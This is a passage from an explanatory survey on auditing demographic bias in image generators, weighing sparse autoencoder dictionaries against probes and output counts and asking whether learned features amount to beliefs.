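Heap and colleagues do not claim that dictionaries find nothing real in trained models. Features in the random copies mostly responded to one or a few specific words at every depth, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words. This difference did not show up in the average scores. The gap between trained and random models was also clearer in the smallest models. All the tests used one family of models and one collection of text.

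Retraining a dictionary with different random seeds can reveal problems that the feature descriptions don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that were stable across seeds collapsed, although the descriptions could still score highly.

### Features with holes in them

A stable feature can still mislead anyone who counts how often it is active. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies two ways in which a broad concept breaks up. One is feature splitting, in which a "mathematics" feature in a small dictionary becomes "algebra" and "geometry" in a larger one. This does little harm if the auditor finds all the parts.

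Feature absorption is harder to notice. One feature in a dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 seemed to mean "starts with S", but it stayed off for the word "short", and a feature for "short" was on instead. The "short" feature's direction contained a small component of "starts with S", and the feature was active strongly enough to supply about as much of that information as the main feature normally would. When the researchers removed this component, the "short" feature no longer helped the model name the word's first letter.

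The same thing could happen to a "doctor" feature. Suppose a generator draws 1,000 doctors, of whom 800 are men and 200 are women. The "doctor" feature is active for all the men but only 40 of the women, because a "female doctor" feature is active in its place for the other 160. An auditor who looks at the pictures where "doctor" is active will find 5% women, when the true figure is 20%. The auditor could also overestimate the share of women. If a "male surgeon" feature instead replaced "doctor" for 700 of the men, and "doctor" stayed active for all the women, the auditor would find 67% women.

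Absorption happens because one merged feature gives a sparser description than two separate ones, as with "female nurse" earlier. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally that an optimal dictionary with the older penalty on the scores has no feature that is active only when another feature is. Every labrador is a dog, so such a dictionary can't have both a "labrador" feature and a "dog" feature that is active for all dogs. Splitting and absorption both avoid this by making the features mutually exclusive, so they are poor evidence that the model lacks the broader concept.

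A strong default creates this kind of hierarchy, which is a problem for audits. If every nurse a generator draws is a woman, "nurse" occurs only with "woman", just as "labrador" occurs only with "dog". The stronger the default, the more likely the "woman" feature is to be off for nurses.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't remove it. They warn specifically against trusting single features to track bias. An auditor can check what a "doctor" feature misses by training a linear probe for "doctor" and listing the pictures where the probe detects a doctor but the feature is off. If most of those pictures show women, the auditor can't use the feature to count doctors.

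A feature's meaning can also change with the data. When Dorrell applied a GPT-2 dictionary trained on web text to other material, it still satisfied his conditions on English Wikipedia, but not on French, German or computer code. One feature that stood for islands and beaches in web text responded to nested indentation in code. Pictures from prompts that name a gender probably differ less from ordinary pictures than code does from prose, but an auditor who trains a dictionary on pictures from those prompts and draws conclusions about ordinary ones should recheck the feature names.

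### The shape of a concept

Changing the type of autoencoder can matter as much as changing the seed. Hindupur and colleagues show that each type presupposes a certain arrangement of concepts in the activations:

| Type | What it presupposes |
|---|---|
| ReLU (the older type) and JumpReLU (a variant with a threshold for each feature) | A flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest |
| TopK | Concepts differ in angle, and each needs about the same number of dimensions |
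| SpaDE (the researchers' own design) | Concepts form clusters separated by distance |

In a test on artificial concepts that needed between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a concept's variation only when k, the number of features that can be on at once, exceeded the number of dimensions the concept needed. In another test, no flat boundary could separate one cluster of points from the others. No ReLU or JumpReLU feature scored above 0.5 for identifying that cluster (on a scale where 1 is perfect), while SpaDE scored 1.

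The researchers also trained all four types on DINOv2's activations for ten categories of photograph. SpaDE's features matched single categories best, and a few, such as those for French horns and petrol pumps, matched perfectly. The researchers don't present SpaDE as the best design for every purpose, since it too depends on an assumption about shape.

A TopK dictionary might therefore describe gender well and race badly if the generator uses many more dimensions for race. That could be one reason DiffLens changed race least, though its experiments don't test this.

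*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines concepts that form curved surfaces rather than single directions. A dictionary can capture such a surface with a group of features whose directions together contain it, or with features that each respond to one part of it. Age may be one such concept. One dictionary might have features for "child", "young adult" and "old", another might divide the range at different points, and neither would have a single feature for age. Both dictionaries would be valid, but an auditor who counted "old" people with each could get different answers.

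### More reproducible dictionaries

One response to seed dependence is to tie the directions to real data, as Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 with archetypal sparse autoencoders for large vision models. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as requiring every direction to lie within the convex hull of the activations, so each direction is a weighted average of real activations. This prevents training from settling on directions far from anything the model produces.

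Choi and colleagues take a different approach. They blame the encoder, which computes all the scores in one quick multiplication. These scores often aren't the best ones for the current dictionary, and training then adjusts the dictionary to fit them. Their method drops the encoder and solves a small problem for each activation x instead:

a = the non-negative scores that minimise ½‖x − Wa − b‖² + λΣaᵢ

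Here W is the dictionary, b is a constant offset and λ sets the strength of the penalty that favours small scores. The method then recalculates the chosen scores without the penalty, updates the dictionary and repeats. It also discourages near-duplicate features from being active together.

This method was compared with six existing types of dictionary on CLIP, DINOv2 and two language models, using three seeds each. Matched directions had an average similarity of 0.84, which was 17.6% higher than the average of the existing types but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The correlation of scores between seeds was 13.3% higher than the best alternative's. In the largest CLIP dictionary, about 9,000 of 12,288 features were consistent across seeds, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU dictionary.

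The CLIP and DINOv2 results bear directly on audits that use those models to describe finished pictures, such as Bohacek and colleagues' search for palm trees. But a dictionary can have high average similarity and still be poor. A version of the method without the safeguard against duplicates had even more similar directions on CLIP (0.85, compared with 0.78 for the full method in the same setting), but 45% of its features were duplicates. The consistent features were also often narrower. The ReLU dictionary had one feature for beer bottles, while the new one had several, for things like bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses, so an auditor counting beer bottles would have to combine them.

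### Is there a right answer to find?

A dictionary can be consistent and still be wrong, so some researchers have asked when training can recover a model's true features, if it has any. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a dictionary has more entries than there are true features, many solutions reconstruct the activations almost perfectly, including some that contain none of the true features.

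Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed set, and that the dictionary may use the right number of features at once. They then prove that a dictionary of size m recovers every feature i that is common enough:

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary makes T(m) smaller, so it recovers rarer features as well as the common ones.

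This predicts that features from a small dictionary should persist in larger ones. The researchers tested the prediction on two models that turn text into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Between 26% and 59% of features also matched across dictionaries trained on different collections of text.

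The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough. A feature for words starting with "a" did become less accurate at medium sizes and then recover. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features at once as the largest, so some splitting may come from setting k too low.

Dorrell, by contrast, concludes that splitting can continue until every data point has its own feature. The two results can both be true, because Dorrell's covers dictionaries with almost unlimited room, while Peng and colleagues consider dictionaries with fewer entries than the model has features. But only Peng and colleagues' result gives an auditor reason to expect a bigger dictionary to be better, and it depends on the assumption that true features exist.

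The proof's conditions are also hardest to meet where defaults are strong. The basic version requires each feature to sometimes occur without each of the others, which fails if a generator draws every nurse as a woman. A second version allows for such hierarchies but still favours common features over rare ones.

### A minimum check for image generators

None of the experiments above used an image generator:

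| Question | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Do features depend on the seed? (Paulo and Belrose; Gerasimov and colleagues) | Language models |
| Do random weights give equally good descriptions? (Heap and colleagues) | Language models |
| Do features have holes? (Chanin and colleagues; Dorrell) | Language models |
| Does the type of autoencoder matter? (Hindupur and colleagues) | Artificial data, a small language model, DINOv2 |
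| Does sparse coding improve consistency? (Choi and colleagues) | Artificial data, two language models, CLIP, DINOv2 |
| Do features persist in larger dictionaries? (Peng and colleagues) | Two embedding models, on text |

These problems come from the training objective and from sparse structure in the data, so image generators probably have them too, though the severity could be quite different. An audit that relies on a dictionary should therefore include at least three checks of its own.

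1. **Repeat the training with other seeds.** Two repeats aren't enough, because a feature that appears in half of all dictionaries would turn up in both a quarter of the time. With five repeats, it would turn up in all of them only 3% of the time. The auditor should also count duplicates and features that are never active, since some of the D-Scope dictionaries used only a small fraction of their entries.
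2. **Train dictionaries of several sizes**, with different limits on how many features can be active. For each one, the auditor should use labelled pictures to measure how often the "doctor" feature is on for male doctors and for female doctors separately. A large gap that appears at only some sizes points to absorption.
3. **Train a dictionary on a denoiser with random weights.** It can't draw its own pictures, so the auditor would feed it partly noised pictures from the trained generator, along with the same text vectors. Someone who doesn't know which dictionary is which should then name the features from both. If the random denoiser also yields a tidy "female nurse" gallery, the gallery is no evidence of what the generator learned.

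The D-Scope researchers trained 150 dictionaries, so an auditor should be able to train a dozen or so and repeat the earlier test of the "female nurse" feature with each one. If six seeds give six different features, but editing any of them turns a similar share of the women into men, the auditor can report that the generator relies on this information, even though no single feature is the right one. If the edit works with only one of the six, the auditor should first check whether the other five dictionaries spread the same direction over several features.

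## Does it tell an auditor more than simpler methods?

Training and checking a dozen dictionaries takes a lot of work, and an auditor who only wants to know whether a generator favours men could fit a probe or count pictures instead. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a test of how well different methods even out the mix of people in Stable Diffusion's images of four occupations. Shi and colleagues published the first results, and Zaleska and colleagues later added steering with probes. The table gives fairness discrepancies (FDs) measured against an even split. The last column divides each FD by its highest possible value and averages the three results.

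| Method | Gender | Age | Race | Average share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 79% |
| DiffLens (dictionary) | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 20% |
| Steering with probes | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 | 20% |
| Latent Direction | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 23% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 40% |

Like DiffLens, Latent Direction works on the U-Net's bottleneck, but it learns its directions without a dictionary. It did much better than DiffLens on race and much worse on gender. On average, the dictionary and the probes perform about equally well.

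These rankings are shaky because Zaleska and colleagues ran only their own method and copied the other results, including those for the unchanged model, from the earlier paper. Any difference in settings between the two teams could look like a difference between methods. Settings matter, since steering with probes scored 0.133 for age in this comparison but 0.273 in the same paper's test of self-attention against cross-attention.

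Chance may also contribute, because both teams steer each batch of pictures towards a randomly drawn class. If a batch holds ten pictures, 500 pictures take only 50 draws, which rarely split evenly between two genders. FD for gender would then average about 0.08 even if the steering worked every time. Without knowing the batch sizes, we can't conclude much from the gap between 0.046 and 0.087.

A low FD is also only indirect evidence that a method has found how a default arises, because the random draw produces the even split. Writing the gender into the prompt does nearly as well and requires no knowledge of the model's internals. In *BiasMap*, Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, Fair Diffusion, on 20 occupations. It cut the average gap between the shares of men and women from 59 to 14 percentage points. For two classes, FD is this gap divided by √2, so FD fell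 from about 0.42 to 0.10. The prompts and the classifier differed from those in the table, but 0.10 is close to what the probes achieved.

Zaleska and colleagues even needed the results of an output audit to set up their steering. Because most of the unsteered pictures showed white adults, they left a batch unchanged whenever the random draw was "white" or "adult".

A gender probe gives a single direction, while the DiffLens dictionary splits gender into parts that Shi and colleagues could name, such as short hair, moustaches and side poses. Few auditors would think of training a probe for side poses. But an auditor could get a similar list more simply by steering some pictures with the gender probe, then asking people or a vision-language model what else changed. Until someone compares the two lists, we don't know how much the dictionary adds.

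### Doubts from language models

Researchers have made more careful comparisons on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the 113-task evaluation that Peng and colleagues cite. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on validation data, first from a set of ordinary methods and then from the same set plus classifiers trained on dictionary features. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a dictionary classifier for 14 tasks, but including dictionary classifiers in the set slightly lowered average performance on new examples.

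Dictionaries didn't improve average performance when examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, even though knowing the right concepts could make up for poor data. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language, dictionary classifiers often did worse than ordinary ones. In the work closest to an auditor's, finding flaws in datasets, dictionaries at first seemed good at exposing misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but Kantamneni and colleagues then got similar results with simple methods.

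*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. The detection score is the chance that a text containing the concept ranks above one that doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and are higher for text that is fluent, follows the instruction and includes the concept.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
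|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat dictionary features at both tasks. It subtracts the model's average activation on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

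The detailed results are more favourable to dictionaries than the headline result. Choosing features with labelled examples closed 90% of the detection gap, so most of the gap came from the automatic labels. Linear probes were excellent at detection but worse than dictionary features at steering. The detection task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they would make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being. They had tried using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data, but linear probes did better. They also cited parallel work.

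Steering results have improved since then. Arad and colleagues scored 0.546 and 0.470 on AxBench by choosing features by their effects. On the same two layers of the larger Gemma model, LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, had scored 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting about 1.07. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) came close to LoRA's reference score by labelling features with the tags people had put on posts in online forums, but prompting still did better. The method first discards features with weak effects, then keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so it tests dictionaries on concepts they handle well, whereas AxBench fixes its concepts in advance.

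Doubts about the dictionaries themselves remain. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading types of autoencoder on artificial data built from known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* says that more ambitious versions are worth pursuing, but that this is different from thinking current ones work well.

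Both improvements in steering came from better ways of choosing features. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needed human labels, and an auditor who has labels for an attribute can already train a probe. The newer results therefore give auditors little reason to use a dictionary for attributes they already have in mind. They don't settle whether dictionaries are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, as Peng and colleagues argue.

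### Bias that the pictures don't show

Another argument for looking inside a generator is that its pictures could be balanced while its internal associations remain biased. The BiasMap researchers (a different team from the one behind *Strike a POSE*) make this claim about Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their measure works as follows:

1. Generate 100 pictures from a prompt such as "A photo of the face of a nurse".
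2. Use cross-attention to map how strongly each part of a picture responds to "nurse" and to gender. The second concept doesn't have to be in the prompt.
3. Mark the 30% of the picture that responds most strongly to each.
4. Measure the overlap between the two regions by intersection over union (IoU).

The average overlap score for gender across 20 occupations was 0.363. Two regions placed at random would score about 0.18, because they would share 9% of the picture and together cover 51%.

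The measure has no direction, so it can't show whether a generator favours men or women. It doesn't predict the size of a skew either. Mechanics had the lowest overlap, 0.175, which is no higher than chance, yet the shares of men and women differed by 88 percentage points. Journalists had one of the highest overlaps, 0.434, and a gap of 2 points. Across all 20 occupations, the paper's figures give a correlation between overlap and skew of about −0.3 for gender and close to zero for race.

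Overlap and imbalance also don't consistently change together when researchers intervene. Fair Diffusion made the pictures much more balanced but raised the overlap slightly, to 0.393. BiasMap's own correction, which pushes the two regions apart during generation, cut the overlap to 0.215 but left a gap of 48 points. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that balanced pictures can conceal a biased representation. But the results would be the same if overlap had little to do with bias. In a close-up of a nurse's face, "nurse" and gender both describe the person in the picture, so their regions would be expected to overlap.

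The researchers checked the measure in two ways. They report that the regions marked for gender were at least 98% accurate up to the threshold they chose. They also compared the region for "race" with those for eight other concepts and found more overlap for concepts closer in meaning. For example, the overlap was 0.40 for "ethnicity" and 0.25 for "language". This second check is partly circular because CLIP supplied the scores for closeness in meaning, and Stable Diffusion also computes its attention from CLIP's text vectors, so similar words should produce similar maps.

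Neither check involves a skew in the pictures. Researchers could test the claim about hidden bias by correcting several generators to the same balance and seeing whether those with more overlap become skewed again when the prompts change.

*Probing intrinsic bias* (*Neurocomputing*, September 2026) responds to a weakness of output audits. FairFace failed to detect 69% of the Native American faces that SDXL generated, and misclassified many others. The paper proposes measuring bias from the generator's own features instead, by comparing how similar they are, at different layers and steps, when it generates images of people with different attributes.

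The evidence for this measure is that trends in similarity at certain layers and steps correlate with the categories that external classifiers use. This agreement supports the measure only where the classifiers work, so it can't validate the measure for Native American faces, where an auditor would need it most. To validate it there, people would have to label the pictures, and the measure would have to predict the counts from those labels for prompts that don't mention race.

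An auditor can also search inside a generator without a dictionary. *SCALEX* extracts directions from the U-Net's bottleneck using only written prompts, with no labels or retraining, and reports detecting gender bias in prompts about professions. This takes much less compute than training a dictionary, but someone still has to write a prompt for each concept.

### Output audits without a fixed list

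Output audits no longer need a fixed list of attributes, which weakens one of the main arguments for dictionaries. OpenBias, for instance, uses a language model to propose biases and can find only those it proposes. For "A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket", it proposed the type of animal and the basket's material, then discarded both because the prompt specifies them. *MineTheGap* searches for prompts that produce biased pictures and generates a more varied set of visual concepts to test.

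*AutoDebias* (2025) uses a vision-language model to detect biases in the pictures themselves, and reports up to 98.7% accuracy for general biases. But people had first removed every picture in which the bias was ambiguous, so accuracy would probably be lower in an ordinary audit.

The automated prompt search by Plitsis and colleagues can also check corrected models, as it did with DiffLens. It needs partial access to the generator, so auditors can't use it on every commercial product.

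| Method | Pictures needed | What it can find | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a chosen attribute | About 100 per prompt for a margin of ±10 points | That attribute | How often it appears, and with which prompts |
| Open-ended output audit | Similar, plus questions to other models | Whatever those models propose or notice | The same |
| Linear probe | About 3,000 (Zaleska and colleagues) | A chosen attribute | The layers and steps where it is readable |
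| Dictionary of the denoiser | 100,000 (Shi and colleagues) to 1.5 million (Surkov and colleagues) | Anything with a recognisable feature | Possible components, with their region and step |

The difference in effort shrinks as an audit grows. Counting 100 pictures for each of 1,000 prompts takes as many pictures as Shi and colleagues used to train their dictionary, and they could then reuse the dictionary. But a dictionary doesn't replace the counting, because an auditor still has to confirm each suspected default in new pictures.

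Coverage is harder to compare. Setting OpenBias's 19 kinds of bias against a dictionary's thousands of features would be misleading, because many features are duplicates, meaningless or irrelevant to any default. A fair test would be to plant known defaults in a generator, for instance by fine-tuning it to draw every umbrella yellow and every bakery with a striped awning. One team would look for them with a dictionary and another with an open-ended output audit, both with the same computing budget and no hints. If the dictionary team found more planted defaults, or found them with fewer false leads, auditors would have a good reason to use a dictionary.

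Access to activations has a clearer advantage for explanation. An output audit can show that "CEO" produces men and "nurse" produces women, and changing a word can show which part of the prompt matters, but neither can show at which layer or step gender becomes predictable. Probes can show this without a dictionary, so the advantage comes more from access to the weights than from the dictionary.

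### What an outsider can examine

Anyone with enough computing power can study the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image and some versions of FLUX.1, because their developers have released the weights. GPT Image 2 had the highest stereotype score in Dai and colleagues' comparison, but OpenAI offers it only as a service.

An auditor who has a model's weights may still lack a usable dictionary. Researchers have trained dictionaries almost entirely on diffusion models. Some generators, such as Google's Parti, instead produce a picture as a sequence of image tokens, much as a language model produces text. An auditor would have to train a new dictionary for such a model and, because it has no denoising steps, couldn't assume that findings about early and late features still apply.

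| What the outsider has | What they can examine |
|---|---|
| Weights of a diffusion model | Pictures, probes, dictionaries and the effects of editing activations |
| Weights of another kind of generator | The same, after training a new dictionary |
| A service that shows its rewritten prompts | Pictures, and the details that rewriting adds |
| A service that hides them | Pictures from the whole product |

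An auditor can still describe the pictures from either kind of service using a feature dictionary built on a separate vision model, as Bohacek and colleagues did with DINOv2.

Prompt rewriting can hide a generator's defaults as well as add new ones. Suppose a generator draws women in 10% of its pictures of CEOs, and the product's language model adds the word "female" to 40% of such prompts. If the generator always follows that instruction, women will appear in 46% of the product's pictures (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 100%). An output audit of the product would show almost no skew, while a probe or dictionary applied to the generator would show a strong one. Both results would be correct, because the audit tests the generator and language model together and the probe or dictionary examines only the generator.

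In this example, the auditor could find the generator's default without a dictionary by counting its pictures with prompt rewriting switched off. If the service displays the rewritten prompts, the auditor could instead set aside the pictures whose prompts contain "female" and would find 10% women among the rest. If the service hides the rewritten prompts and doesn't let users turn rewriting off, an outsider can measure the 46% but can't tell how much of it comes from the generator.

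## Is a feature something the model believes?

Researchers sometimes write about generators as if the models had a view of the world. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023), for example, asks how a generative model perceives the world and refers to the model's "internal knowledge". In an audit, wording like this can overstate a modest result.

Suppose a generator draws men in 90 of 100 pictures for "a photo of a doctor", and its dictionary has a "male doctor" feature. An auditor might make any of five claims:

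1. **The information is present.** The activations show whether the doctor will be a man. The auditor needs a probe or feature that predicts gender in new pictures and does much better than a control task.
2. **The model uses the information.** Changing this part of the activations changes the doctor's gender and little else, and random edits of the same size don't.
3. **The information sets the default.** It is part of the reason why the plain prompt gives 90 men and not 50. The auditor needs edits within the normal range, made on runs of the plain prompt, that shift the share of men.
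4. **The default misdescribes the world.** The auditor needs the actual share of men among doctors in a named country and year.
5. **The model holds it to be true that doctors are men.** The evidence needed for this depends on what a belief is.

None of these claims guarantees the next. A layer can contain information about gender that later layers don't use. A generator that drew equal numbers of male and female doctors would still use information about gender to give each one a consistent face, so showing that a model uses this information doesn't explain why its pictures are skewed. And no experiment on activations can show that a default misrepresents the world, but an auditor can show this by comparing the model's pictures with employment statistics, without examining its activations.

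### What it takes to represent something

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), sets out three conditions for saying that part of a language model represents a property. One of her examples is close to the doctor case. In an invented test, GPT-3 reads that a doctor told a patient "she was unwell" and answers that the patient was unwell. When "he" replaces "she", it picks the doctor. A natural explanation is that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male, and Harding asks what would have to be the case for that to be true:

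- **Information:** a probe can predict the property from the activations.
- **Use:** removing this information, and nothing else, makes the output worse in the way one would expect.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property, in which case correcting them should improve the output.

To test for use, a researcher needs an edit a that makes the property harder to read from the activation h. Harding requires that

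H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every accurate probe g that could plausibly stand in for the way later layers read the property. H is the uncertainty of the probe's prediction. Probes for other properties, such as age, should give nearly the same predictions as before. Nobody can check every possible probe, so she suggests training several and treating them as a sample.

The phrase "in the way one would expect" rules out edits that merely damage the picture, such as one that replaces the doctor with a grey blob. An edit that gave the doctor an androgynous face would be better evidence.

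The idea of misrepresentation is harder to apply to a generator. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify who the doctor is, so an activation that leads to a man isn't wrong. It can be wrong only when there is a real picture to compare it with, as in training. An auditor could add noise to a photograph of a female doctor, caption it "a photo of a doctor" and run the denoiser for one step. If a probe classifies the activations as "man", and moving them towards "woman" brings the denoiser's estimate closer to the photograph, then the activations misrepresented her.

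Even this would be a mistake about a single photograph. If nine in ten training pictures with such captions show men, "probably a man" is the best guess when the noise hides the face. A generator could therefore reproduce an unrepresentative training set perfectly, misrepresent nothing in Harding's sense, and still give a false impression of who practises medicine.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its own conditions, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a task. On either account, passing the tests shows only that a component of the model represents something, and Harding explicitly limits her conditions to components. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also points out that probing, as usually described, finds concepts such as "cat" and not propositions such as "the cat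 sat on the mat". One can believe a proposition such as "most doctors are men", but not a concept such as "male doctor".

### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for belief in language models, which a model can meet to varying degrees. They look for an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce text. To apply their standards to an image generator, an auditor must first turn its defaults into claims, such as "the sky is usually blue" or "doctors are usually men".

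To meet the first standard, accuracy, the claims must be mostly true on settled questions the model should be able to answer. One false claim about doctors wouldn't disqualify a generator, since people have false beliefs too.

Coherence means that the claims fit together. The prompts "a doctor" and "a physician" should produce about the same share of men. If the generator draws men in 80% of pictures of doctors under 50 and 95% of pictures of older ones, its figure for "a doctor" should lie in between. An auditor can check coherence without knowing the true figure. Some published methods for reading beliefs from language models have failed much simpler checks. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to the test data for one set of probes, and the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

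Uniformity requires the model to mark truth the same way across subjects. Nothing in the dictionaries described so far looks like this. A "male doctor" feature and a "red rose" feature are separate directions, and neither contains a recognisable tag for "true". Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement, and they expect better tools, including sparse autoencoders, to make it easier to meet.

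Their last standard, use, is narrower than Harding's. The model must rely on the mark as a believer relies on a belief, so that switching it from true to false makes the model worse at its tasks. Steering a generator from male to female doctors doesn't test this, because it changes what the picture shows without changing what the model takes to be true.

Developers train generators to predict the noise in captioned pictures, a goal with no obvious connection to truth. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that such a goal rules out belief. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some areas as a by-product. Similarly, information about what hospitals look like helps a denoiser predict noise.

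A better reason for doubt is that a picture is not a claim about the world. The same picture of a male doctor could show a typical doctor, an unusual one or a character in a film. Suppose a generator always gives dragons wings, and experiments show that a "winged dragon" feature is responsible. This would not show that the model believes dragons are real. If the evidence about male doctors is of the same kind, it supports the conclusion that the model believes doctors in pictures are usually men, but not yet that it believes most doctors are men.

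### The case for calling it a belief

Some philosophers don't think belief requires an explicit internal representation. On Daniel Dennett's view, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this test for language models and suggests that an explicit internal representation may be sufficient for belief but isn't necessary. On Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, believing something means being disposed to act, think and feel roughly as a believer would. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses narrower versions of this account that count only behaviour.

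Dennett thought beliefs were more than a convenient way of talking. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) recounts his thought experiment about Martians who can predict everything humans do from physics alone. He argued that if they didn't also see humans as having beliefs and desires, they would miss objective patterns in human behaviour. Similarly, an engineer who could calculate every pixel from a generator's weights and the noise might miss that the generator treats doctors, physicians and surgeons alike.

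On these views, a stable default might count as a belief if "it believes doctors are men" correctly predicts the pictures for "a hospital corridor" and "a medical conference". But "it draws doctors as men" predicts the same pictures and assumes less. Dennett's approach also requires more than one regularity. As *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes it, the hypothesis that the system is rational and has beliefs, desires and intentions must explain its behaviour well. *AI Wellbeing* similarly requires a system's dispositions as a whole to be those of something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. A generator only draws pictures, which seems too narrow a range of behaviour to meet either requirement.

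Saying that the model believes something would be more useful if it predicted something that the default alone doesn't. An auditor could try the prompt "a typical doctor in a country where nine in ten doctors are women". A person who thought that doctors are usually men, and who wanted to draw a realistic picture, would use the new information and draw a woman. The generator might draw a woman just because the prompt contains the word "women", so the auditor should compare the results with those for "a country where nine in ten patients are women". A generator that responded sensibly to many such pairs would be combining information much as a person with beliefs does.

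Developers can also build something more like a belief into the system around a generator. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) describes an agent with an explicit "belief graph" of the things a picture might contain, their attributes and their relations. "Belief" has a definite meaning there, but it concerns which picture to generate, not what doctors are like.

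### Which settings show the belief?

A generator may not have a stable default. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing only the sampling settings of a trained model changes the amount of bias. They varied the strength of guidance, the number of denoising steps and the amount of fresh noise added during sampling.

They trained small models on handwritten digits, most with a background colour typical of that digit, and on faces, where most young people were women and most old people were men. They also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". A vision-language model labelled the gender of the faces.

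The share of men in Stable Diffusion's pictures of lawyers tended to rise with the number of denoising steps. It ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% between 6 and 250 steps, so the share of women fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even the smallest sample had 673 pictures. The quality score levelled off early, but the share of men kept rising.

The digits changed more. In one test with two kinds of digit, changing only the number of steps raised the share with the expected colour from 46% to 74%. Adding fresh noise affected the colour only in the middle of the run.

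Stronger guidance also increased the bias, from below the level in the training data to above it. For the faces, the paper gives that level as 95% in some places and 99.5% in others, so it is unclear how strong the guidance had to be for the bias to exceed it. The bias increased with guidance whichever figure is correct.

Roos and colleagues ask which settings reveal the distribution that the model really learned, and suggest that a very large number of steps comes closest. More steps reduce numerical error, but they don't remove the effect of guidance, which replaces the model's own estimate s with:

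s(prompt) + w · (s(prompt) − s(no prompt))

Here w is the guidance strength. Unless w is zero, even a perfect calculation follows a different path from the one the model learned. Using many steps and no guidance would therefore approximate the learned distribution best, but few users would choose those settings because the pictures fit the prompt less well.

The rough statement that Stable Diffusion draws lawyers as men holds at every setting, so we could attribute a loosely worded belief to the model, but not a precise degree of belief, because the pictures give no reason to choose 95% over 99%. For the digits, even the rough statement depends on the settings. Dennett's test applies most naturally to the whole system, including its settings, because the whole system produces the behaviour. Someone who locates the belief in the weights can say that it stayed the same at every setting, but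 then has to explain which setting expresses it faithfully.

### Which layer, and which answer?

A similar problem arises within a single run. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) studied four models that answer questions about pictures. For each of 15 occupations (not including doctors), it used 60 generated pictures of people whose gender wasn't visible.

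Researchers compared the models' answers with the models' internal activations. For each patch of a picture, they projected the activation into the space of the model's word vectors and found the 20 nearest entries in a list of gendered words, such as "mother" and "husband". They scored the patch by the balance of female and male words among those 20, then averaged the strongest 5% of patch scores.

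Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe what the person was doing. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, and usually chose "male". The researchers then asked all four to guess "male" or "female".

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Guesses of "male" (range across models) | Leaning of the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | Male |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% | Female |
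| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% | Female |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% | Female |
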